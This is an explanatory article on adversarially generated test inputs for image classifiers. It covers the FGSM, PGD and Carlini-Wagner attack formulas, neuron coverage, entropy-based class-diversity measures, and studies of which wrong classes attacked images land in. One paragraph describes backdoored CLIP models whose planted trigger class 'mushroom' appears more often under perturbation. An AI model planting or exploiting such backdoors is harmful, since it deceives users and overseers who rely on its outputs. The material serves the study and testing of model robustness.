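# How adversarial perturbation affects the class diversity of generated inputs and coverage metrics

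## What are adversarially generated test inputs and neuron coverage?

An adversarially generated test input is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, with a small change computed to make a neural network answer wrongly. Security researchers studied such inputs first, and software engineers then adopted them as an easy source of test cases. Engineers often score a set of these inputs by its neuron coverage, which is the share of the network's internal units that the set activates. Neither the error count nor the coverage score shows which wrong answers the network gave, so someone reading only those two numbers would not notice if a hundred different images all received the same label.

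### The classifier and its test suite

Most of the research uses image classifiers. Such a model takes an input $x$, a list of pixel intensities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and assigns it to one of a fixed number of classes. Two datasets recur: MNIST, which holds 28×28-pixel greyscale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9, and CIFAR-10, which holds small colour photographs in ten categories. Inside the model, each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer yields one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $Z(x)_i$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

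$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model is on an example. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, $L = -\log F(x)_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. An attacker uses the same loss but holds the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

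A test suite is the set of inputs used to test a trained model, usually labelled examples held back from training. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) objects that these examples may exercise only a small part of what the network has learned, and that labelling more data by hand costs too much.

### Three attacks

An attack adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$. To keep the image recognisable, the attacker limits the size of $\delta$, usually measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. This limit is the perturbation strength, ε. With ε = 0.1, the attack can change all pixels at once, making each lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the full range.

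The oldest of the three methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of change in each pixel that would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the signs of the gradient and moves every pixel by ε. Small changes can have a large effect because they add up across pixels. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs and average weight magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the weighted sum by $\varepsilon m n$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ε = 0.1 shifts the sum by 78.4 times the average weight magnitude. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%, and that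 of a stronger network to 89.4%. Training the stronger network on such examples reduced its error on them to 17.9%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point within the allowed distance of the original image and iterate

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

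where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ is a projection that moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart from one another but at very similar loss values. They conjecture from this that no other method relying on gradients alone will find much worse errors, and PGD has become a standard attack partly on the strength of that argument.

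Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and push the loss as high as it will go. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that does the job:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

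The function $f$ compares the logit of a chosen wrong class $t$ with the logit of its best rival. It is positive while the rival leads, and it keeps falling as $t$ pulls ahead until the lead reaches the constant κ. A bare win is therefore enough at κ = 0, while at κ = 20 the attack can keep lowering $f$ until $t$ leads by 20. A search over $c$ balances the two terms. The formula has no ε, so the size of the perturbation is a result of the attack and not a setting, which complicates comparing PGD with CW "at equal strength". *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) used ε values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for PGD, but varied κ over 0, 20 and 40 for CW.

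### Targeted attacks, untargeted attacks and success

A targeted attack aims at one particular wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. The FGSM and PGD formulas above are untargeted, since they push the input away from the correct label $y$; the CW formula is targeted, since it pulls the input towards $t$. Each method has both forms. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, sets the two versions of FGSM side by side, and the targeted one is

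$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

which lowers the loss for the target instead of raising it for the truth.

The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks matters a good deal for class diversity, meaning how evenly the model's predictions on a suite are spread over the possible classes. In a targeted attack, the tester picks the wrong class that the model should predict. In one of their set-ups, Carlini and Wagner draw this target at random from all the incorrect labels, which spreads the predictions over those labels by construction if the attacks succeed. In an untargeted attack, the tester does not pick the class, and the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If that probability falls to 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 whether the remaining 0.99 goes to one other class or is split among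 nine. The objective therefore neither rewards varied predictions nor penalizes sending every image to the same wrong class. Harel-Canada and colleagues used untargeted attacks because they wanted to see which classes the perturbations would lead to.

Attack success rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the model classifies wrongly. For a suite $T$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(T) = 1 - \text{accuracy on the perturbed version of } T$$

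If a model labels 30 of 100 perturbed images correctly, the rate is 0.70. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity the misclassification ratio. This definition can slightly overstate an attack's success, because a model that is only 80% accurate on clean images scores 0.20 without any attack, and a targeted attack that misses its target still counts as a success if it causes an error. The rate also gives every error the same weight, so it is 0.70 whether the 70 misclassified images are all labeled 8 or are spread across all ten digits.

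### Why testers use attacks to make inputs

Harel-Canada and colleagues compare adversarial test generation to fuzzing, in which a tester feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to find failures. An attack also provides the correct label if the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. The original label then still holds, and any other prediction is an error that nobody had to check by hand. Whether a perturbation is small enough depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues defend ε = 0.25 on MNIST on the grounds that each pixel is roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people can easily read the altered digits. That defence does not apply to colour photographs.

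Yang and colleagues compared two gradient-based attacks, FGSM and PGD, with DeepHunter, a tool that alters images to increase coverage, on four datasets and nine models. The attacks uncovered more errors, but retraining a model on the failures they found did not repair the failures DeepHunter had found, or vice versa. A generator can evidently find many failures and still miss whole kinds of them.

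### Neuron coverage

Testers of conventional software have long used code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a test suite executes, to find what their tests miss. A bug in a line that no test runs will stay hidden. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only on the input 0xdeadbeef, which random testing will almost never hit. For a neural network, they imagine a picture, such as one of a clown, that strongly activates both a neuron for noses and a neuron for the colour red, and that the model mistakes for a car. An ordinary test set is unlikely to contain such a picture.

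Code coverage itself is no help here, because a network runs much the same code on every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting neurons. Neuron coverage is the number of neurons that at least one input in the suite activates above a threshold $t$, divided by the number of neurons in the network:

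$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists\, x \in T,\ \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

A neuron coverage figure means very little without its threshold. Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with six neurons, five in a hidden layer and one at the output, after rescaling the activations in each layer to run from 0 to 1. Four of the six activations are above 0, so coverage at threshold 0 is 4/6, or 0.67. Only one is above 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 0.17. Coverage in real networks also depends on the threshold. On unperturbed images, one of their MNIST models had a coverage of 95% at threshold 0 and 1.2% at 0.75.

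A neuron counts as covered once any input activates it. Suppose one image activates neurons 1 to 4 of the six, and a second activates neurons 3 to 6. Together they cover all six, and adding a third image cannot lower the score. Pei and colleagues, and later Harel-Canada and colleagues, print the formula with "for all" ($\forall$) where it should have "there exists" ($\exists$). Read literally, their version would count only neurons 3 and 4, which both images activate, giving 0.33, and adding inputs to a suite could never raise its score. Their descriptions in words make the intended meaning clear enough, and Yang and colleagues print the formula correctly.

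Neuron coverage is only partly analogous to code coverage. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a network has no explicit branches; a neuron with a low output has less influence on the layers after it. The tester must also choose the threshold at which a neuron counts as active, whereas no such choice is needed to tell whether a statement ran. The value of code coverage is itself in question, since Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work that found little correlation between it and defect detection. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers that use coverage to generate test inputs, select them or judge whether a suite is adequate. They identify an underlying assumption that higher coverage makes errors more likely to surface, and they list the link between coverage and the aims of testing among the field's open problems. Later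 metrics refine the count, for example by dividing each neuron's range into sections, but they start from the same assumption.

### One output is a poor test

Another tradition in software testing looks at a program's outputs and ignores its internals. In *Coverage and fault detection of the output-uniqueness test selection criteria*, Alshahwan and Harman (2014) studied the rule of preferring inputs whose outputs differ from those already seen, since a program that returns the same page to every request has probably followed the same path each time. Alshahwan's *Output Diversity as a Test Selection Criterion* reports that output uniqueness correlated with statement, branch and path coverage at 0.85, 0.83 and 0.97 on six web applications. Output uniqueness also found 92% of the real faults that branch coverage found, and a further 47% that such techniques had missed.

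Harel-Canada and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks. They give the example of a suite with equal numbers of inputs from every class, for which the model always predicts the same label. Applying the idea here requires distinguishing the classes of the inputs from the classes the model predicts. *NPC* (2022), a paper on a rival coverage metric, argues that a suite containing only dogs cannot reveal errors in other categories, which is true but concerns the inputs. If a model classifies every digit in a balanced suite as 8, the suite does reveal errors on the nine other digits. But it doesn't show the model mistaking a 4 for a 9 or a 7 for a 1, so a tester would learn nothing about those confusions, however high the attack success rate.

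Counting distinct outputs is also too coarse a measure of diversity for a classifier. *Test Set Diameter* (2015) makes the general criticism that output uniqueness only measures whether two outputs differ, and it uses graded distances between tests instead. If a digit classifier labels 91 images as 8 and one image as each of the other nine digits, the suite has ten distinct outputs, the same as a suite with ten images predicted in each class. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore use evenness, an entropy-based score that runs from 0 when all predictions fall in one class to 1 when they are spread uniformly across classes.

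In this literature, "diversity" can mean input diversity or class diversity. Input diversity is how much the test inputs differ from one another, and a tester can measure it without running the model. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of image models in which a geometric measure of input diversity was better than neuron-based coverage at finding faults and took less computing time. Class diversity depends only on the model's predictions. Adversarial perturbation can lower or raise class diversity with little effect on input diversity. A hundred different photographs still differ from one another after a change of at most ε per pixel, even if the model now gives them all the same label. Conversely, Carlini and Wagner took one image of each MNIST digit and perturbed it into each of the nine wrong classes, mostly without visible change. Ten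 near-copies of the same handwritten 3, one unaltered and nine perturbed this way, would have perfect class diversity but hardly any input diversity.

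## How is class diversity measured, and how far is it independent of attack success?

Evenness, the score that Harel-Canada and colleagues use for class diversity, starts from a tally of how many inputs the model assigns to each class. If $p_k$ is the share of predictions that fall in class $k$, out of $K$ possible classes, then

$$J = \frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

A class with no predictions adds nothing to the sum. The numerator is the Shannon entropy, $H$, which measures how hard it is to guess the predicted class of an input picked at random from the suite. The denominator, $\ln K$, is the maximum value of $H$, reached when all classes are equally common. If a digit classifier labels half the images 3 and the other half 8, $H$ is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and $J$ is 0.69/2.30, or 0.30.

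The ecologist E. C. Pielou proposed the index in 1966 to describe how equally the individuals in a community are divided among its species. *Does Evenness Even Exist?* (Alroy, 2025) explains that ecologists divide by the logarithm of the number of species observed. With that denominator, the suite of 3s and 8s would score a perfect 1, because the two observed classes are equally common, and a suite of only 8s would give 0 divided by 0. Harel-Canada and colleagues, who brought the index into network testing as "output impartiality", divide by the logarithm of the number of classes the model could have predicted. This is the better choice for a classifier, since a tester knows the full list of classes and wants the score to drop when some of them disappear.

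### Effective numbers and largest shares

Evenness is hard to interpret because it is on a logarithmic scale. Jost (2006) points out in *Entropy and diversity* that a community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, yet its entropy is only 4 bits, compared with 3. Jost therefore takes the exponential of the entropy. For predictions, $e^H$ is the effective number of classes, which is the number of equally common classes that would have the same entropy. An evenness of 0.70 on a ten-class problem corresponds to only five effective classes, half the maximum.

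The logarithm also makes evenness unsuitable for comparing datasets with different numbers of classes. A model that uses half its classes equally often scores 0.70 if it has ten classes and 0.90 if it has a thousand. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) gives similar figures for communities whose effective number of species is half the actual number: $J$ is 0.50 with four species and 0.89 with 512.

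A simpler measure is the share of predictions that fall in the most frequent class, or in the $k$ most frequent. It suits the "dominant labels" that *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) discusses for universal perturbations (single perturbations that change the prediction of most inputs). But it ignores how the remaining predictions are distributed. Suppose 45% of predictions fall in one of ten classes. The effective number of classes is 6.7 if the other 55% are spread equally over the remaining nine, but 2.9 if they are split equally between two.

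The largest class's share of predictions limits evenness, so it can be used to check published figures. Harel-Canada and colleagues report an evenness of 0.26 for a suite of digits in which 45% of the predictions are for one class. With ten classes, their formula gives at least 0.30 for such a suite, even if the other 55% all fall in a single second class, so one of the two numbers must be wrong.

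### The same success with different diversity

Attack success depends on the true labels, but none of these diversity measures uses them. Diversity and success need not rise together, as can be seen with 900 images of digits, 90 per class, all classified correctly before the attack.

| What the attack does | Attack success | Evenness | Effective number of classes | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
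| Nothing | 0% | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Turns every prediction into 8 | 90% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Sends each class to the next | 100% | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Moves 35 images from each other class into 8 | 35% | 0.82 | 6.7 | 45% |
| Moves 10 images from each other class into 8 | 10% | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20% |

An attack can have a higher success rate than another and still reduce class diversity less. In a test set with 90 images of each digit, an attack that turns every prediction into 8 succeeds on 90% of the images, because the 90 real 8s are still classified correctly, but it leaves only one predicted class. An attack that shifts each class to the next, so that 0s become 1s and 9s become 0s, succeeds on every image, yet each class still receives 90 predictions.

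In the fourth row, the model labels 405 images as 8 and 55 as each of the other digits. The success rate is 35% only if the images that did not become 8s keep their correct labels. The same totals could arise with every image misclassified, if 45 images from each of the other nine classes became 8s, the other 45 moved to the next of those nine digits, and the real 8s were split evenly among the nine, ten to each. Evenness would still be 0.82, but the success rate would be 100%. For a balanced suite that the model initially classifies correctly, the predicted totals determine only the minimum success rate, which is the sum of the amounts above $1/K$ in the classes whose share of predictions exceeds $1/K$.

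Evenness is not completely independent of attack success, though. It can be 1 at any success rate, but a weak attack moves too few images to lower it much. If 10% of the images change class, evenness cannot fall below 0.94, and at 50% it cannot fall below 0.53. It can reach 0 only at a success rate of exactly 90%. Evenness will therefore tend to fall as an attack gets stronger because there are more errors, even if they favour the same class to the same degree at every strength. A later section describes the separate diagnosis needed to distinguish this effect from a real change in where the errors go.

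These figures also depend on the suite being balanced. If a suite contains only 8s and the model classifies them all correctly, the evenness score is 0, and an attack could only raise it.

### Evenness over the successful attacks

One way to remove most of the dependence on success is to calculate evenness over the destination classes alone, that is, over the wrong classes to which the model assigns the successfully attacked inputs. If $s$ is the success rate, $c_k$ the share of the correct predictions that fall in class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of the successful attacks that land there, then

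$$p_k = (1-s)\,c_k + s\,q_k$$

Evenness over all predictions uses $p_k$, and destination evenness uses $q_k$. When $s$ is small, the correct predictions dominate $p_k$ and hide how the errors are distributed across classes. In the last row of the table, all 90 successful attacks land in the same class, so destination evenness is 0, while evenness over all predictions is 0.98. A tester who looked only at evenness over all predictions would conclude that diversity had barely changed.

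Evenness over all predictions is useful for describing the range of outputs the suite exercises, right or wrong, and destination evenness is useful for describing the variety of the failures. If the suite contains only one true class, only $K-1$ destinations are possible, so the denominator of destination evenness should be $\ln(K-1)$.

Destination evenness can still mislead, because it combines the errors from all the true classes. It is 1 for the attack that turns each digit into the next, so that every 4 becomes a 5, yet that attack produces only ten of the 90 possible confusions between digits. Detecting this pattern requires the full table of true against predicted classes, which grows with the square of the number of classes and reaches a million cells for a thousand classes.

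*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives such a table for untargeted FGSM at ε = 0.2 on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Weighting its rows by the number of images in each class gives an attack success rate of 90%, an evenness of 0.83 over all predictions and a destination evenness of 0.82. The two evenness scores are close because most of the predictions are errors. The effective number of destination classes is about 6.6, and 73% of the misclassified images are labelled 8, 5 or 2. The individual rows are less even than the totals. For example, 69% of the 0s are classified as 5s.

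Wei and colleagues also report an entropy, but they calculate it from the ten class probabilities for each image and then average over images. It measures how uncertain the model's predictions are for individual images, not whether different images get different labels. For the 1s in the same experiment, it is 3.27 bits, almost the maximum of 3.32, so the class probabilities are nearly equal, yet the model labels 52% of those images as 8s.

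### How much can 100 inputs tell?

Harel-Canada and colleagues built each suite from 100 randomly chosen images, with equal numbers from each class, which is a small sample for estimating ten shares. Suppose an attack would on average produce the 45% case above, turning 39% of the images in every other class into 8s. Across suites of 100 images, the standard deviation would be nearly 5 percentage points for the share of 8s and about 0.04 for evenness. Two suites could easily differ in evenness by 0.1 just because they started from different images. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation of evenness would be about 0.004.

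Small samples also bias evenness downwards, since chance alone makes some classes more common than others. For $N$ predictions over $K$ classes, the expected shortfall in entropy is roughly $(K-1)/2N$. With 100 predictions drawn at random from ten equally likely classes, the average evenness is 0.98 instead of 1, which hardly matters. The bias is worse for destination evenness, because it uses only the successful attacks. If an attack succeeds on ten images and their destinations are completely random, the average score is about 0.77. A weak attack can thus look more concentrated than a strong one merely because it has fewer successes, so destination evenness is hard to interpret without the number of successes.

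Alroy, who doubts that evenness is a useful concept even in ecology, found it unstable in real data. After resampling the counts in a large set of species inventories, Alroy obtained a rank correlation of only 0.79 between the original and resampled values of $J$. Removing the most common species from each inventory changed the ranking slightly more, with a correlation of 0.76. Sensitivity to the most common class is less of a problem here, since a tester wants a score that reacts strongly to one dominant class, but the objection about resampling applies fully to small test suites.

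### Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance

Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked whether their perturbed images still looked natural, using two scores from research on image generators. One of these, the Inception Score, also partly measures class diversity.

Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in 2016. It uses Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image $x$, Inception gives a probability $p(y|x)$ for every class $y$, and averaging these over all the images gives $p(y)$. The score is

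$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, show that its logarithm is a difference between two entropies:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

The first term is high when the images as a whole cover many classes. The second is the average entropy of the predictions for single images, and it is low when Inception puts most of the probability for each image on one class. The score ranges from 1 to 1,000.

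If every image is realistic and Inception assigns each one to a single class with probability 1, then $H(y|x)$ is 0 and the score is $e^{H(y)}$, which is again the effective number of classes. A set with ten equally common classes scores 10. If five of those classes disappear, it scores 5, and if only one is left, it scores 1, although no image has become less realistic. Ten equally common classes would also score 5 if Inception split its probability equally between two of them on every image. A fall in the Inception Score is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that images have become less natural.

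The Inception Score also cannot replace evenness, because its labels come from Inception rather than the network under test. If an attack makes a CIFAR-10 classifier label every photograph "frog", evenness falls to 0. Inception may still classify the trucks and horses correctly, so the Inception Score would hardly change.

Inception's labels also fit CIFAR-10 badly. Barratt and Sharma found "moving van", "fox squirrel" and "milk can" among the ten labels it assigns most often to CIFAR-10 images. Its predictions had an average entropy of 4.7 bits on those images, compared with 2.0 on ImageNet photographs and 6.5 on random pixels, so by this measure CIFAR-10 images are closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. Barratt and Sharma recommend using a classifier trained on the dataset being evaluated, as does *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017).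 Barratt and Sharma also consider 5,000 images too few to estimate the shares of 1,000 classes, which makes scores from suites of 100 images very doubtful.

Adversarial perturbation can raise the Inception Score. Barratt and Sharma altered a generator's images with repeated gradient steps, targeting each of the 1,000 classes in turn. The altered images scored 900 out of a possible 1,000 but looked no more like natural photographs than before.

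The other score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares two sets of images and does not use class labels at all. Heusel and colleagues introduced it in 2017. It takes the activations of Inception's final pooling layer, normally 2,048 numbers per image, and summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers, as if they followed a Gaussian distribution. The distance between the two Gaussians is

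$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means the two sets are more alike. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the distance is 0.25, so FID also rises when a set of images becomes less varied. This is again variety in Inception's features. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured FID between the perturbed images and the originals, so a perturbation that barely affects Inception's features would leave FID low even if the network under test gave every image the same label. Sample size is a problem here too, because 100 images can vary in at most 99 independent directions, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features.

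## Which wrong classes do attacked inputs land in, and does strength change this?

In most published measurements, the wrong label that an untargeted attack produces depends on what the image shows, so cats are labelled as dogs and 4s as 9s. This need not reduce a test suite's class diversity much, because dogs labelled as cats replace the cats labelled as dogs. Diversity drops sharply only when images from many classes get the same wrong label, which researchers have reported less often.

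Errors are "source-dependent" if their destination depends on the true class, as in the earlier example of an attack that turns each digit into the next. A destination is "shared" if errors from most true classes land in it, as happens with 8 when an attack turns every prediction into 8.

### Handwritten digits

Two older studies of MNIST published complete tables of how often each digit was mistaken for each other digit. Wei and colleagues (2018), whose table the previous section used, applied untargeted FGSM at ε = 0.2. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, ran 40 steps of untargeted PGD at ε = 0.3 against a seven-layer network. For each true digit, the table below gives the most common wrong label and its share of that digit's errors.

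| True digit | FGSM, ε = 0.2 (Wei and colleagues) | PGD, ε = 0.3 (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (73%) | 6 (39%) |
| 1 | 8 (53%) | 7 (33%) |
| 2 | 5 (44%) | 7 (26%) |
| 3 | 5 (33%) | 5 (77%) |
| 4 | 8 (60%) | 9 (54%) |
| 5 | 8 (39%) | 9 (39%) |
| 6 | 8 (32%) | 5 (66%) |
| 7 | 8 (44%) | 3 (39%) |
| 8 | 5 (45%) | 3 (38%) |
| 9 | 2 (34%) | 4 (48%) |

In both the FGSM and PGD studies, the most common wrong label accounts for 46% of a digit's errors, averaged over the ten digits. These labels overlap more under FGSM, where the most common wrong label is 8 or 5 for nine of the ten digits. Under PGD, six different digits are the most common wrong label for at least one other digit.

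This overlap affects diversity considerably. With each true digit weighted equally, the PGD errors have a destination evenness of 0.94, or 8.7 effective classes, compared with 0.82 and 6.6 for the FGSM errors. The most common wrong class receives 20% of the PGD errors and 30% of the FGSM errors. The PGD errors therefore depend fairly clearly on the true digit, while the FGSM errors depend on it only partly, because 8, 5 and 2 receive errors from nearly every other digit.

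The two studies used different networks, attacks and strengths, so we can't tell which of these explains their different results. A tester should not assume that attacked MNIST digits will be classified as 8.

Some wrong classes are also much rarer than others. In the FGSM table, about 1% of all errors land in 6, and no 3 became a 6. Wei and colleagues also tried the targeted form of FGSM on an image of a 1. The attack turned it into an 8 at ε = 0.1 and a 7 at 0.15, but needed 0.3 to turn it into a 2 or 3. At the strengths they tried, up to 0.4, it never became a 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9. These failures probably occurred more because a one-step attack is crude than because of any barrier in the model, since Carlini and Wagner could turn each digit into all nine others.

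### Photographs mostly go to similar classes

On CIFAR-10, the best-known confusion is between cats and dogs. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) attacked an ordinarily trained classifier with 20 steps of untargeted PGD; the paper's experiments use ε = 8/255, about 3% of the pixel range. The classifier labelled over 40% of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs. A classifier trained with a method that gives extra weight to such pairs labelled 30.6% of the dogs as cats. Hou and colleagues conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at similar classes, which the next section discusses. The two errors largely cancel out in the class totals, however, so they have little effect on class diversity.

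*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) reports a similar result for larger groups of classes. It applied PGD with 20 steps and ε = 8/255 to a ResNet-18 image network. The network had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on perturbed images. Six of the CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. The attack moved images between animal classes fairly easily, but its success rate was almost zero between animals and vehicles.

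Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) measured the overall strength of this tendency in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* by counting the errors that stayed within the same coarse label, such as a ship labelled as an airplane. They used the same 20 steps and ε = 8/255, and compared the errors on attacked images with those the models made on unperturbed ones.

| CIFAR-10 model | Errors within the same coarse label, clean images | Same, attacked images |
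|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84% | 80% |
| Adversarial training | 84% | 76% |
| TRADES | 77% | 77% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs on an image and on its perturbed copy. If the wrong label were random, about 47% of errors would stay within the same coarse label, so all the figures are well above chance. They are also close to the clean figures, so by this measure an attacked model makes far more mistakes than an unattacked one, but of much the same kind.

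Ma and colleagues report inconsistent numbers for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 coarse groups. They state that 37% to 39% of misclassified attacked images land in a wrong class within the correct coarse group, slightly above the shares for clean images. But the accuracies they report elsewhere for the same dataset and attack imply about 25% for the standard model and 20% for TRADES, which would be below the clean shares. Both sets of figures are far above the 4% expected by chance.

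Targeted attacks can also reach more distant classes. Ma and colleagues ran one that tried each class outside the correct coarse group in turn, and it succeeded against the standard CIFAR-100 model on all 1,000 images they tested.

The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021), used PGD (ε = 38/255) and CW (κ = 20) to produce 289,244 adversarial examples from 19,025 photographs that seven models all classified correctly. Of these examples, 71% received a label from the top five predictions for the unperturbed photograph. The paper also gives the count as 215,717, which would be 75%. This is presumably a typing error for 205,717, which would match the 71%.

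The errors also tended to stay within natural groups. The model labelled 84.6% of the perturbed canines as a different canine, whereas a random wrong label would be a canine 13% of the time, because canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes. The tendency is just as clear in small groups. For arachnids, which have nine classes, the figure was 52%, against less than 1% by chance.

Three features of this study limit its relevance to ordinary test suites. It counted only examples that transferred, meaning images perturbed against one model that also fooled another. The attacks as described pull each image towards a selected class on the first model, so the errors are "untargeted" only in that nobody chose the second model's answer. The perturbations were also large, at 38/255, which is almost five times the ε that the CIFAR-10 studies used.

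All these photograph studies show that errors go to similar classes, but the errors could still be concentrated in a few classes, so this doesn't establish diversity. If an attack made a classifier label every animal in CIFAR-10 as a cat and every vehicle as a truck, all the errors would stay within the same coarse label, yet only two predicted classes would remain and evenness would be 0.29. Likewise, all the ImageNet dogs could in principle be labeled as the same breed. The destinations seem more likely to vary, since most of them were already among the top predictions for the individual photograph. Confirming that would require the totals for each predicted class, which measures of similarity leave out.

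### Reports of a shared destination

Untargeted attacks on ordinary photographs can push many inputs into the same few wrong classes. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) compared a hand-designed CIFAR-10 network with several designed by evolutionary search, using the basic iterative method (BIM), an attack that repeats FGSM in small steps. With 50 steps and a limit on the largest pixel change, the hand-designed network and one evolved network labelled most of their misclassified examples as birds or cats. Three other evolved networks labelled theirs as cats most often.

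Another evolved network, DENSER, misclassified most examples of a given class into a small set of wrong classes that depended on the true class. In some other networks, the same attack on the same dataset tended to push examples into the same wrong class whatever their true class. A result for one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another.

The clearest recent report of many classes being mistaken for the same one involves hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point instead of three colours. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) found that adversarially trained models misclassified inputs from many classes as "Meadows" on PaviaU and as "Grapes untrained" on Salinas, two standard sets of aerial images. On ordinary optical images, the errors were spread more evenly, with no dominant class. The paper attributes the difference to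 the large number of closely correlated wavelengths. However, Meadows is also by far the largest class in PaviaU, and a model that falls back on the most common class when uncertain would produce much the same pattern.

An attacker who has tampered with the training data can choose a wrong class for many perturbed inputs to land in. They do this with a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training that makes a model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. *InverTune* (2025) studied backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. The planted answer was "mushroom", and adversarial perturbation made the models predict it much more often. The increase was 97% for the most affected model and between 37% and 61% for three others. If most predictions fall into one class, the model itself may therefore be compromised, whatever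 the perturbation strength.

By contrast, the universal perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) did not consistently steer a CLIP model towards one class, although dominant labels are best known from universal perturbations. The MNIST suite in which 45% of the predictions were for one digit comes from an experiment on neuron coverage, which has its own section below.

### Does concentration grow with strength?

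Hardly any study reports which wrong classes inputs land in at two or more perturbation strengths, with the model and images held fixed. This comparison is needed to test whether a stronger perturbation concentrates the errors in a few classes. Lower evenness over all predictions is not enough to show this, because evenness tends to fall as errors increase anyway.

There is good evidence that attack strength changes which wrong class a single image lands in. Wei and colleagues applied untargeted FGSM to one image of a 1 at several strengths. The model still labelled it 1 at ε = 0.05, but labelled it 7 at 0.1 and 8 at 0.2. The wrong classes recorded at one strength are therefore an unreliable guide to those at another. These changes can spread errors across more classes or concentrate them in fewer, depending on where the other images land.

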